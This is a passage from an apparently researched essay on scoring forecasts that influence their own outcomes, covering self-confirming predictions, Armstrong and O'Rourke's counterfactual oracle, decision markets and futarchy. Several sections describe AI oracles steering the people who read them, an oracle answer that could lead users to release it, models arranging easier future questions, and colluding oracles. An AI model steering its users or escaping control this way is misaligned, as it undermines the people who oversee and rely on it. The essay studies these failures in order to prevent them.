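The forecaster gains from steering in proportion to g and loses from inaccuracy in proportion to g′. If the city chooses g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio g ÷ g′ is 1/K everywhere, so a large K makes the error small. With K = 50, the forecaster's best report in the fish example is 0.62 and the true chance is 0.61.

The drawback is that the stakes vary greatly with the true chance. With K = 50, the rule penalizes a given error about 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the city demands more accuracy. A person might earn millions for care at one probability and a few cents at another, and a model trained this way could predict poorly wherever the stakes are low.

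Even this expensive solution fails with three outcomes. Suppose the panel can endorse the proposal, reject it or send it back for amendment. The possible forecasts now form a triangle, and a proper rule gives each honest forecast an expected score. The forecaster can move her report along a curve in the triangle on which this score stays the same. If the panel reacts to such moves by shifting towards outcomes that pay her better, a small lie of this kind earns more than any nearly honest report. Oesterheld and colleagues show that whatever rule the city picks, some panel will react in this way, and that the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the panel's sensitivity to the forecast when that sensitivity is small.

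They suggest changing how the forecaster learns instead. Suppose a model forecasts 0.7, but panels that read that forecast endorse only 65% of the time. Its next forecast is 0.65, then 0.625, and so on towards 0.6. Each update treats the panel's behaviour as fixed and adjusts the forecast to match it. Training that nudges each forecast towards the recorded verdict can work like this, whereas reinforcement learning that favours the best-scoring reports would move the forecast to 1. If developers try several training methods and keep the one with the best average score, they reintroduce the reward for steering the panel.

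### The impossibility theorem and two ways round it

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, begin with a seemingly easier problem. Suppose panellists never see the forecasts, but the city uses them to decide which of two proposals to put to a panel. The true chance of endorsement is 0.5 for the fish proposal and 0.25 for a proposal to label the menus. These chances don't depend on the forecasts, a property Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance. Forecast-invariance guarantees that a correct pair of forecasts exists.

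A forecaster may expect a better score from reporting a false forecast when her forecasts determine which proposal the panel judges. If the city picks the proposal with the higher forecast, an honest forecaster sends the fish proposal to the panel and expects a Brier score of 0.25. If she instead reports a false 0.2 for fish and her honest 0.25 for labels, the city picks labels and she expects a better score of about 0.19. The panel never judges the fish proposal, so her false forecast is never tested. If the city instead picks labels only when the fish forecast is at most 0.4 and the label forecast is at least 0.4, she does best to report 0.4 for both. She then expects a score of 0.21, and her forecast is false even for the proposal the panel judges.

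Their impossibility theorem generalises this example to any scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a slightly wrong forecast on an easy question can score better than a correct forecast on a hard one. For every such rule, some way of acting on forecasts makes a false report about the judged option score better than a true one, even with forecast-invariance. The problem remains even if every option always has some chance of being chosen.

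Boeken and colleagues offer two ways around the theorem, and also mention work by Rubi Hudson in which forecasters compete against one another. The first way is to pay the forecaster mainly in whatever the decision-maker wants, plus a small bonus for accuracy. If the city wants endorsements, it could pay 1 for an endorsement and add 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). The honest forecaster then expects 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, while one who diverts the city to labels expects about 0.41. This works if the chances are forecast-invariant, the city always picks the best option according to the forecasts, and the city knows a minimum gap in value between the options, so that it can keep the bonus smaller than that gap.

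These conditions are awkward for value questions. The city has to say in advance what it wants, and if it wants endorsements, it gives the forecaster a stake in getting them. The scheme also doesn't help when the panel reads the forecast, because the chance of endorsement is then no longer forecast-invariant. The city could restore invariance by asking for a separate probability for each number it might print, such as 0.6 if the panel reads 0.6 and 0.8 if it reads 1, but it would still have to choose which number to print. If it chose the number at random, ordinary scoring would work again, but the city would be giving some panels a number it knew to be false.

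The other way round the theorem removes the reward for making the panel easy to predict. Of the two terms in the expected Brier score, only (p − f(p))² measures inaccuracy. The city can't observe f(p), but it can estimate this term without bias if at least two panels vote after reading the same number. With two panels whose votes are y₁ and y₂, the estimate in Boeken and colleagues' paper simplifies to

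(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

If the panels vote independently, the expected penalty equals (p − f(p))². In the fish example, the expected penalty is now 0 for reporting 0.6 and 0.04 for reporting 1, so the forecaster does better by reporting honestly.

This method requires that a fixed point exist and that each question go to two panels, so a city with 20 panels could ask only ten questions. The proof also assumes that the forecaster knows the panel's true chance of endorsement, which in practice she usually has to guess. Suppose she is 70% sure that every panel would endorse a proposal and 30% sure that every panel would reject it. She expects y₁ and y₂ to be equal, so for her the formula reduces to (y − p)², the ordinary Brier score, which again rewards steering. The method removes the reward for reducing chance differences between panels, but not the reward for reducing uncertainty about residents'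 views, which may well be the larger source of uncertainty on value questions.

### A panel that would confirm either forecast

All these remedies aim at a fixed point, which is most useful when there is only one. To illustrate a bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues use a reaction with three, and the same formula could describe residents who are reluctant to stand apart from their neighbours:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

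The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the middle one is unstable. If the city publishes 0.55, the chance that a panel accepts the proposal is slightly lower than 0.55, and if the city keeps publishing the updated chance to new panels, the forecasts fall to 0.1. If it starts at 0.65, they rise to 0.9. So "most panels would reject this" and "most panels would come to accept this" would each be true if the city published it.

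Both of these honest reports have an expected Brier score of 0.09, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. If the forecaster is free to shade the truth, she can lower her expected score to about 0.078 by reporting close to 0, or to 0.054 by reporting 1. Reporting 1 does better because this panel follows a confident yes more readily than a confident no, which has nothing to do with fish. A steep enough exponential rule favors the forecast near 0.9, and its mirror image favors the one near 0.1, so the official who picks the formula would in effect pick the verdict. The two-panel penalty is zero at all three fixed points, so it doesn't distinguish between them either.

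A long track record wouldn't help either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can efficiently learn to make calibrated predictions of events they influence, even when f has jumps, if they can randomise. When they succeed, the outcomes look as if they were drawn from the stated probabilities, so an observer could conclude that the forecasters have no influence. If two identical cities had many proposals like this one, and one city's model always published 0.1 while the other's always published 0.9, both models would be perfectly calibrated and have the same average score, but the cities would end up with opposite policies.

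Perdomo argues that calibration alone is too weak a goal, and that a good performative forecaster should sometimes steer the outcome. In one of his examples, a calibrated forecaster has an expected squared error of about 0.25, while one that predicts 0 or 1 has an error of 0.01. This is a fair point when everybody wants a predictable outcome, but making a panel's verdict on fish more predictable doesn't make it wiser.

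### What else could choose between them

If the procedure defines reflective endorsement, the printed number is part of the procedure, and both verdicts stand. Whoever chooses the number is then choosing between two procedures, and so has a large share in deciding what residents count as endorsing. The city can choose on other grounds, such as fairness or the consequences of each policy, but it would then be using its own values to answer a question it meant to put to residents. Asking residents afterwards which number they would rather have read may not help, since each group could approve of the one that led to its own view, just as Deborah would be glad of whichever child she had.

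On the measuring reading, if residents' considered view is a definite yes or no, at least one of the two self-confirming forecasts leads most panels to the wrong answer, however well it scores. The city could look for evidence that doesn't depend on the published forecast, for example by withholding it from some panels. It could also show a panel the opposite forecast halfway through. If people who first read 0.1 and people who first read 0.9 agree after seeing both, that is some evidence that residents have a considered view which the forecasts had obscured. If they still disagree, residents' values may be under-defined on this question, in Gloor's sense, and there may be no considered view for a better forecast to predict.

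Oesterheld and colleagues see some safety in training methods where accidents such as the starting value determine the fixed point, because the model then isn't selecting an outcome to serve a goal. That is better than letting it select the outcome that scores best, but "the model started at 0.65" is a poor reason for a city to change what it buys. It would be more honest to tell residents that the verdict seems to depend on which forecast they hear, even though this announcement will also affect them.

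### Informing a panel and steering it

One could object that a forecast's influence is not a problem, because people who deliberate should learn from good evidence, and a good forecast is evidence. If a model's forecast is based on many earlier panels in which people usually came to care about fish once they knew the biology, a panellist would be unreasonable to ignore it. Likewise, nobody thinks an expert witness has corrupted a jury's verdict merely by changing it.

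This is right up to a point, but it works much better on the measuring reading. If earlier panels were tracking something, their conclusions are evidence about it. If a panel's vote creates the endorsement, "you will probably say yes" gives a panellist no reason to say yes, except perhaps a wish to agree with the others. Even on the measuring reading, a fixed point partly reflects the forecast's own influence. In the first example, the panel endorses with probability 0.6 when it reads 0.6 and 0.3 when it reads 0, so half of the 0.6 depends on printing 0.6 instead of 0. A panellist who treats the whole number as independent evidence about fish, or about her neighbours, is counting that influence as support for the forecast.

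Chan points out that if every possible report changes the outcome, an expert can't avoid manipulating it in a strict sense. Influence alone therefore can't distinguish steering from informing. A better test is how the forecaster chose the number. A forecaster who asks what the panel will do, and adjusts the report until it matches, is trying to inform. One who compares the verdicts that different reports would produce, and picks the report with the best payoff, is steering, even if the number turns out to be accurate. A forecaster can avoid steering by publishing the fixed point, the report that matches the outcome it produces, if there is only one, but choosing among several settles something that the evidence left open.

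The test is hard to apply from outside, because a printed 0.9 looks the same however the forecaster arrived at it. The city can at least check whether the forecast still influences panels after it has been explained to them. It could tell half its panels how the model is scored, what the number is based on, and that a different number might have led to a different vote. If the informed panels still move towards endorsement and can point to facts about fish that changed their minds, they have probably learned something from the forecast. If the effect disappears among the informed panels, the other panels were probably following the number.

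Giving reasons along with the number would also help. A panellist can check a claim about how fish respond to injury and reject it if it is wrong, but she can do little with a 0.9 alone except trust or resist it. Forecasters can also use reasons to steer the panel, since a forecaster paid by the Brier score has the same incentive to select persuasive facts as to distort the probability. The city would need someone without a stake in the score to choose the briefing.

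## Scoring a forecast only when nobody has seen it

A forecaster has a motive to steer a panel because her score depends on how people vote after reading her forecast. The city can remove that motive by scoring her only on panels that never saw the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a scheme of this kind called the counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it. They wanted a reward that would give such a system no reason to choose that answer.

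Their other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers thought to be safe. That wouldn't help the city, because a single printed number is enough to influence a panel.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

Suppose the city convenes its 20 panels and hides the model's forecast from each with probability 10%. Each question then goes through four steps.

1. The model reports a probability p, and a sealed system stores it before anyone can read it.
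2. A lottery decides whether to hide the number. Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding it "erasure".
3. If the lottery doesn't hide the number, the model gets zero reward and its part ends. Only then does the city print the forecast in the briefing.
4. If the lottery hides the number, the panel deliberates without it, a clerk enters the vote, and the sealed system computes the score.

Let I equal 1 if the lottery hides the number and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

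R = I × [1 − (p − y)²],

where y is the panel's verdict. In the running example, a panel that reads p endorses the fish proposal with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. Suppose a panel that reads no forecast endorses it with probability 0.5. The model's expected reward is then

0.1 × [1 − (p − 0.5)² − 0.25] + 0.9 × 0 = 0.075 − 0.1(p − 0.5)²,

which is highest at p = 0.5. The reaction 0.3 + 0.5p doesn't appear, because it affects only panels whose votes earn the model nothing. When the city scored every panel, the model did best by reporting 1. Here, a report of 1 would still push the panels that read it to 0.8, but it would cut the expected reward from 0.075 to 0.05. As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) puts it, whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability.

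The lottery's result must be withheld from the model until it has answered. If the model had the result and people were going to read the forecast, every answer would score zero, so the scoring would give it no reason to be honest. The hidden panels also have to meet and vote, because the quality of the forecasts people read depends on how well the unread ones are scored.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the network's forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5. The network learned only from cases where its forecast was hidden, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public forecasts did not fall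 to zero, because it was still predicting what each company would have earned if the forecast had stayed hidden.

### The same idea as ordinary supervised learning

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that most of this is familiar machine learning. In supervised learning, a system gives an output for each input, and a training program adjusts it to bring that output closer to a label from elsewhere. If an image classifier guesses "dog" for a picture of a cat, the guess doesn't change the label. In Dai's terms, erasure just means the lottery has picked this question as a training episode. Whoever produces the label may see the question but not the system's answer, so a hidden panel can know everything about the fish proposal except the forecast. Training also continues while the system is in use, which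 lets it adjust as residents change.

Christiano argued for random selection because it means the checked cases can't differ noticeably from the others. This is true of the questions, since the model can't distinguish a fish question whose forecast will be hidden from one whose forecast will be printed. But the outcomes may still differ if reading the forecast changes the vote.

A reward isn't strictly necessary either. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adapted the design to a system that simply predicts the next observation from the ones before it. When the lottery hides a prediction, the system's record gets a special message saying so. The system always predicts what would come next if that message had just arrived. This works if, for any two predictions p and p′,

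P(y | history, hidden, p) = P(y | history, hidden, p′),

so that a hidden prediction makes no difference to what follows. The system can also predict without assuming the message, and the gap between its two answers measures the forecast's influence. For the fish panel, the answers would be 0.5 and 0.6, the one number that remains correct after people read it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the forecast is hidden only inside the system's planning model. The city would then never have to withhold a forecast, but it couldn't check whether the model was right about unaided panels unless it sometimes held one.

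### Which endorsement the city wanted to know

Suppose the model reports 0.5 and the city prints it. The panel then endorses the proposal with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. The forecast is five percentage points too low for this panel, though it would have been right for a panel that hadn't seen it.

The council needs 0.55 if it has to warn a fish supplier about the likely verdict, but 0.5 if it wants to know what residents would conclude from the briefing and from one another. If it prints 0.5, it should include the condition, as in "a panel that had not seen this figure would endorse with probability 0.5". Even that wording would probably influence some readers. To leave the panel's chance at 0.5, the council would have to print 0.4, which is wrong whether or not the panel has seen the forecast.

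On the defining reading, the question only has to name one of the two panels, but on the measuring reading the city has to ask which panel measures better. A forecast of 0.5 without reasons gives panellists no facts about fish, which is a reason to prefer the panel that didn't see it. But a panellist who kept quiet because she thought nobody agreed with her might be right to feel encouraged by the forecast.

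Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the unread answer "describes the wrong world". It assumes that nobody has read it, which is false once people have, and they consulted the oracle so that its answer would influence them. The objection is strong in Heitzig's example of a founder who asks whether her startup will succeed. It is weaker for the city, which is more like a teacher who wants to know what her pupils think before they hear her opinion, knowing that they will hear it.

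Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range. For the fish panel, the range runs from 0.5, the chance without a forecast, to 0.6, the value the city would reach if it kept printing the updated chance. Heitzig proves that this range is self-consistent if the panel's reaction never jumps or falls as the printed number rises, and if printing a range never causes a reaction outside those that printing its individual values would cause.

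The rule also handles a panel that would confirm a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9. If panels without a forecast endorse with probability 0.55, the range is 0.1 to 0.55. If they endorse with probability 0.65, it is 0.65 to 0.9. The residents' starting point determines the range, so the system cannot choose it. Panels that see no forecast are a good way to learn that starting point, but the city would still need panels that read forecasts to learn the other end of the range.

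### A model that cares about later questions

The reward formula assumes that the model optimises only its score on the current question. If it also optimises next year's scores, it can again benefit from printed forecasts. These add nothing to its current score, but they could steer the city towards proposals whose verdicts are easy to predict. Hudson and colleagues (2023) observe in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that a model maximising its total accuracy would have an incentive to get many easy questions quickly, while one minimising its total error would have an incentive to get no more questions.

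Armstrong and O'Rourke end each episode before anyone reads the answer, but switching a system off doesn't determine its goals. The training method has more influence on them. In the discussion under Dai's post, one commenter imagines a method that scrambles a network's parameters whenever it fails a question and leaves them unchanged when it succeeds. After a long run, the surviving network is likely to be one that arranges its own future successes. Common methods adjust a network to do better on each episode separately, so they don't directly reward arranging future successes, although a network could still acquire longer-term aims by accident.

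The city could unknowingly bring the problem back by renewing the contract of whichever vendor has the best ten-year record. This would favour models that made their later questions easier, even if every individual score followed the formula.

### What a hidden panel still knows

Other forecasts can still influence a panel when one is hidden from it. Officials who find the page blank may ask another company's model and put its answer in the briefing. The first model will then learn to predict a panel that has read its competitor's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again after an erasure. Hudson and colleagues doubt that people would obey, since they could rephrase the question or split it into parts. A panel can also guess a hidden forecast from a related one. For example, a forecast about buying fish for hospitals can help it guess the hidden one about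 fish for schools.

Residents on hidden panels have also spent years reading the forecasts the city did print. So the model learns what residents would endorse without this forecast, which may be far from what they would have endorsed if nobody had ever published a forecast. Hiding more forecasts would narrow the gap, but the city would get less use out of them. Hudson and colleagues considered asking about a world in which oracles can't exist, but no lottery can produce training cases from that world, and it might be too different from ours to be informative.

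### Oracles that predict one another

Suppose the briefing normally prints forecasts from two models, A and B, and a separate lottery decides whether to hide each one. When A's forecast is hidden, the panel usually still sees B's. For simplicity, assume the panel reacts to a single visible forecast in the usual way, and ignore the rare cases in which both are hidden. If A reports a and B reports b, A's best report is 0.3 + 0.5b and B's is 0.3 + 0.5a. Both reports are best only when a = b = 0.6.

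Each model would have reported 0.5 on its own, so together they have returned to the self-confirming forecast the design was meant to avoid. With the panel that has several self-confirming forecasts, they could arrive at 0.1 or 0.9. Hudson and colleagues give the example of two AI companies whose oracles both predict semiconductor prices.

A single lottery for both models solves this, because a hidden panel then reads neither model's forecast and both models do best by reporting 0.5. The city can require a single lottery for its own briefings, but not for a forecast that a newspaper publishes.

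### What the training data leave undecided

Training the model on past questions isn't equivalent to using the lottery, though it would be easier, as Hudson and colleagues explain. The model's forecasts never affected outcomes in historical data, so a model that takes its own influence into account and one that ignores it would make the same predictions in training. They could behave differently once people read their forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) likewise warns that a model trained only on history may exploit its influence when it knows it has some.

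Random hiding gives some evidence about which kind of model the city has. A model that tries to predict what will happen, averaged over the 90% of cases that people read and the 10% that they don't, would report about 0.58 for the fish panel. It would lose only about 0.007 points per verdict on hidden panels. The city would need about 600 hidden panels to detect that loss with the two-standard-error test used for audits.

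*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the consequences of published forecasts out of the current training run. The predictor estimates what would follow if somebody set the published number by hand, and separate code selects what to release, using criteria that people can inspect. Observed outcomes may enter the dataset for a later model, but only as ordinary observations. If several forecasts would confirm themselves, the code can favour the safer one. That makes sense for a forecast of a bank run, but for the fish panel somebody would first have to decide which verdict is safer.

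### Evidence from language models

Language models can learn from outcomes they didn't influence. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to forecast real events using only earlier information, rewarding it with a proper scoring rule once the events had resolved. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error halved. This is much like training on hidden cases, except that the forecasts were about factual events. The result doesn't show how the model would behave if people acted on its forecasts.

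*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposed a test of that. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, ask it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, and check whether it favours simple experiments. They would then repeat the test after telling the model that they will ignore its answer. Nobody seems to have published results from this test.

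A related experiment suggests that the city should hide forecasts from the model rather than ask it to imagine not having seen them. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured how far those details moved the log-odds of a "yes". For GPT-4.1, the average shift was 3.85. When they told it to answer as it would have without knowing the details, its distance from the answers it gave without them grew to 9.24. For the smaller Qwen model, the distance rose from 1.34 to 5.46. Adding a version of the case without the details, and asking the models to consider only that version, didn't bring either model back to its original distance.

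The method that worked let a model consult a fresh copy of itself that had never received the details. The models usually deferred to the copy but sometimes overrode it. Both models are now old, and setting aside a fact about a loan applicant differs from predicting an uninfluenced panel. Still, an instruction to "forecast as if nobody will read this" is a poor substitute for a panel that hasn't seen the forecast.

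### Whether unaided deliberation is the right standard

The model learns to predict the vote of a panel that doesn't see its forecast, so the forecast can't influence that panel's deliberation. A printed forecast still influences the panels that read it, but the model gains nothing by choosing it for that effect.

Whether residents should care about the unaided verdict in particular is a separate question, since a forecast based on many earlier panels can be good evidence. The best reason to withhold the forecast anyway is that people would otherwise see their predicted conclusion before they had thought about the issue.

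The city can hide only the probability and give every panel the facts behind the forecast, such as the suppliers' quotes that usually settle worries about the price of school meals. The 0.5 would then describe well-informed residents who made up their own minds. Some residents might still want to know what people like them tend to conclude, as patients ask a doctor what others in their position chose. For them, the panel that saw the probability may be the better judge.

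## When only the chosen option is ever judged

Hidden forecasts and random audits both depend on the city being able to have a panel judge any proposal it chooses. The city can't do this for purchasing policies that residents can judge only after living with them for a year. Given two such policies, A and B, the city adopts the one with the higher forecast, and a panel later votes only on that one.

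The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that traders could supply such forecasts. In his decision market, people bet on each option's outcome in a separate market, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the best price. The organisers cancel all bets on the other options and return the stakes. Hanson later extended the idea to government as futarchy, in which people vote on how to measure success and market prices determine the policies.

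### Why a false forecast can pay

The forecaster who diverted the city from the fish proposal to menu labels could do more damage here. Suppose she believes that residents would endorse A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. If she reports both numbers honestly, the city adopts A and her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she reports 0.05 for A and keeps 0.1 for B, the city adopts B, nobody ever tests the 0.05, and her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so she gains by steering the city to a policy that she believes residents have a 90% chance of rejecting.

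The forecaster gains by steering the choice toward the worse option whenever that option's probability is further from 0.5 than the better one's. If both probabilities were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this would happen half the time. She wouldn't gain by steering here if A's probability were 0.95, because her expected penalty from an honest report would then be 0.0475.

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a hospital deciding whether to give extra care to patients who have a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. If a forecaster honestly reports both figures, the patients get the extra care and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that extra care would make death even more likely, the hospital withholds it and the forecaster expects a better score, 0.09.

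Paying forecasters for improving on the current price doesn't solve the problem. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who thinks the right figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the price for A, and only if the manager hires A. So the expert has a reason to push B's price below 70%, even though B is the better developer.

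The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010. They proved that if the decision-maker always takes the best-looking option, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier score does, makes honest reporting the best strategy for a lone forecaster. They also showed that no scoring rule does so for the traders in a decision market.

### Taking every option sometimes

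In 2011, Chen and colleagues showed that choosing by lottery, instead of always taking the best-looking option, avoids the result. The city gives every option some chance of adoption, draws one, and divides the forecaster's score by the adopted option's chance. This is the audit payment with the chance of adoption in place of the audit rate.

Suppose the city adopts the option with the higher forecast 98% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and pays 1 minus the Brier score, divided by that chance. For an honest forecaster the expected payment is

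0.98 × (0.76 ÷ 0.98) + 0.02 × (0.91 ÷ 0.02) = 1.67.

The chances cancel, so she gains nothing by changing which policy the city is likely to adopt. Reporting 0.05 for A now lowers her expected payment to about 1.37.

Chen and colleagues also proved that every option must have some chance of being chosen. If two forecasters disagree only about an option the city will never adopt, any given pair of reports earns them both the same expected payment, so no scoring rule can make each strictly prefer her own honest report.

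The less likely an option is to be chosen, the more the city must be ready to pay for a forecast about it. At a 2% chance, it could owe nearly 50 for a single forecast, and at 0.1% nearly 1,000. A city that can pay at most 20 has to give each option at least a 5% chance. With ten options, it will choose one other than its favourite at least 45% of the time, and with more than 20 it can't afford the scheme.

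The proof assumes that forecasters are indifferent to risk and that each considers one report at a time. A trader who can come back later may still mislead the others first and then profit from their mistakes. The proof also assumes that the city will obey the lottery. Chen and colleagues concede that this is "simply not credible" for their manager, who would have to hire the slower developer whenever the lottery required it. If forecasters expect officials to redraw after an embarrassing result, they again have an incentive to steer the decision.

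Forecasters must also not care which policy wins, which is a lot to ask when the options are moral. Under the 98% lottery, a forecaster who wants B favoured loses least by reporting about 0.35 for both policies, with B slightly ahead. This lowers her expected payment by 0.125 and raises B's chance of adoption from 2% to 98%, so she will do it if B's adoption is worth more than about 0.13 to her. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for forecasters with a stake in the decision, but the people who know most about farmed fish may have stakes that are hard to quantify.

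### Paying the adviser in endorsements

The city could instead align the forecaster's interests with its own. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an adviser who recommends an option and predicts its outcome, and a decision-maker who always follows the recommendation. They show that a scoring rule that never rewards bad advice amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the outcome.

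Let a share pay 1 if residents endorse the adopted policy, and let the price rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the adviser buys more. An adviser who believes the chance of endorsement is q keeps buying until the price reaches q, which reveals his probability. If he stops at p, he earns

py − p²/2,

where y is 1 if residents endorse the policy and 0 if they don't. With honest reports, he expects 0.18 if the city adopts A and 0.005 if it adopts B, so he recommends A. The formula equals half of y minus the Brier score. The adviser is therefore earning money for endorsement as well as for accuracy, much as in the first remedy that Boeken and colleagues proposed.

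Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can't also reward the adviser for predicting anything about the option's outcome except its expected value to the decision-maker. For a yes-or-no verdict, this restriction loses no information, because the expected value is the probability of endorsement. But suppose the panel can also send a policy back for amendment, and the city values that half as much as an endorsement. A policy certain to be sent back then has the same expected value as one with an even chance of endorsement or rejection, so the city can't pay the adviser to say which kind it has.

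Ordinary markets let people bet against the chosen policy. When there are several advisers, none of them may do this, because anyone who profits from the policy's rejection has a reason to recommend B.

In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020), the same two researchers ask how large the shares should be if the decision-maker doesn't know what the advisers' research costs them. To limit her worst-case loss, she should give each of n advisers 1/(n + 1) of the profit, or half if there is only one. Their argument also implies that she should always take the option that looks best and never draw lots. A company can pay these shares out of its profit, but a city would first have to decide how much money an endorsement is worth. An adviser whose pay depends on later endorsement will also favour policies that residents come to accept, including any that gain acceptance by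 changing the residents who judge them.

### Two forecasters whose scores cancel

Hudson keeps the ordinary scoring rule and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster is paid the other's Brier score minus their own, so the payments sum to zero. The city ranks each policy by the more favourable of its two reports and adopts the highest-ranked one.

Suppose both forecasters believe 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. If both are honest, they each earn zero on either policy, so neither cares which one the city adopts. If one reports 0.05 for A while the other reports 0.6, the city still adopts A, and the liar expects to lose 0.3025. If both report 0.05 for A, the city adopts B, but then either could switch to 0.6, make the city adopt A and expect to gain 0.3025. Honesty by both is therefore an equilibrium. The guarantee is stronger than that, because in every equilibrium the city takes the policy it would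 have taken if it had known the true probabilities.

Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that achieves this and treats outcomes alike must have the same zero-sum form. So developers who train forecasting models are unlikely to get this property by accident.

The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can gain by lying, at least if the city averages the two reports, which Hudson allows because officials may not want to ignore the less favourable one. Suppose both forecasters believe the probability is 0.5 for A, but the first believes it is 0.1 for B while the second reports 0.45. If the first is honest, the city adopts A and both score zero. If the first reports 0.04 for A, the averages become 0.27 for A and 0.275 for B, and the city adopts B. The first forecaster then expects to score 0.35², about 0.12, because it thinks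 the rival's report for B is too high. Using the more favourable report blocks this particular lie, but the city then follows whichever forecaster is more optimistic, even when the optimism is an honest mistake.

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The training deliberately let models improve their scores by influencing the choice. Models with no safeguard became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but less accurate across all eight, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With models trained on zero-sum scores, both accuracy across all eight actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

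In a second test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Making two slightly different predictions from the same model compete eliminated the steering faster and more fully than removing the reward for it. This is mildly encouraging for forecasters who disagree a little, but two companies' models would disagree much more than two versions of one model about what residents will come to think about fish.

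### When being chosen is itself a clue

A price in a decision market can mislead even if nobody lies. Suppose residents would endorse policy A with probability 0.8 if fish suppliers are cheap and 0.2 if they are expensive. The two cases are equally likely, so the probability on today's information is 0.5. But the council will see the suppliers' quotes after trading closes and will adopt A only if the suppliers are cheap. Bets on A count only if the council adopts it, so a sensible trader values them at 0.8. If residents would endorse policy B with probability 0.6 regardless of the quotes, an official who commits to A today because its price is higher has picked the worse policy.

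The 0.8 is a correct probability of endorsement given that the council adopts A, but it isn't the probability that would result from adopting A today. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, describes a society under futarchy that makes a bad decision for this reason. The argument became prominent ten years later, when *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compared such prices to the finding that people with high vitamin D levels die less often. Those people are also richer and thinner, so the finding doesn't show that vitamin D helps.

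Letting the market make the decision does not remove the problem, as Dynomight shows with an example of two coins. The organisers will toss whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar for heads, and cancel bets on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. A trader who expects others to discover which kind B is should pay more for B than for A. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will toss it, and she will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back.

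Bolton Bailey turned the puzzle into a real market in which B's nature would be revealed a day before the close. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, although everyone knew that A had the better chance of heads. By the close, the prices reflected the real chances.

Dynomight also argued that no payout formula can fix this as long as the organisers return the stakes on rejected options. Two traders who agree completely about what happens if the option goes ahead will receive the same payout under any such formula, even if they disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Chen and colleagues used essentially the same argument to prove that every option needs some chance of adoption.

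In the comments on the post, So8res objected that the coin argument covers only bids that don't decide the outcome. Someone who accidentally pushes a bad coin's price over the threshold should sell, rather than conclude that other people must know the coin is good. On this view, prices for unlikely options are unreliable, but the market may still choose the right option. Dynomight accepted this for a trader who knows that hers is the last bid, but worried that everyone would then wait until the final second to bid.

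In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices can be badly biased in the coin cases. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. His remedies are to let insiders trade, to announce the moment of decision just before it comes, and to offer "wait" as an option when the timing is uncertain. This seems right for the suppliers' quotes, which the council could publish before trading closes. It is less clear how officials would publish their own moral leanings, which could also predict how fairly they will run a policy.

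In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the market would have approved. Random rejection does less harm than randomly adopting bad ideas, and it shows what happens when a favoured change doesn't go ahead. But it doesn't satisfy the condition that Chen and colleagues found, because a change with a low price still has no chance of adoption, so a forecaster who reports 0.05 for a good proposal still won't be checked.

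### Sixteen films and one judge

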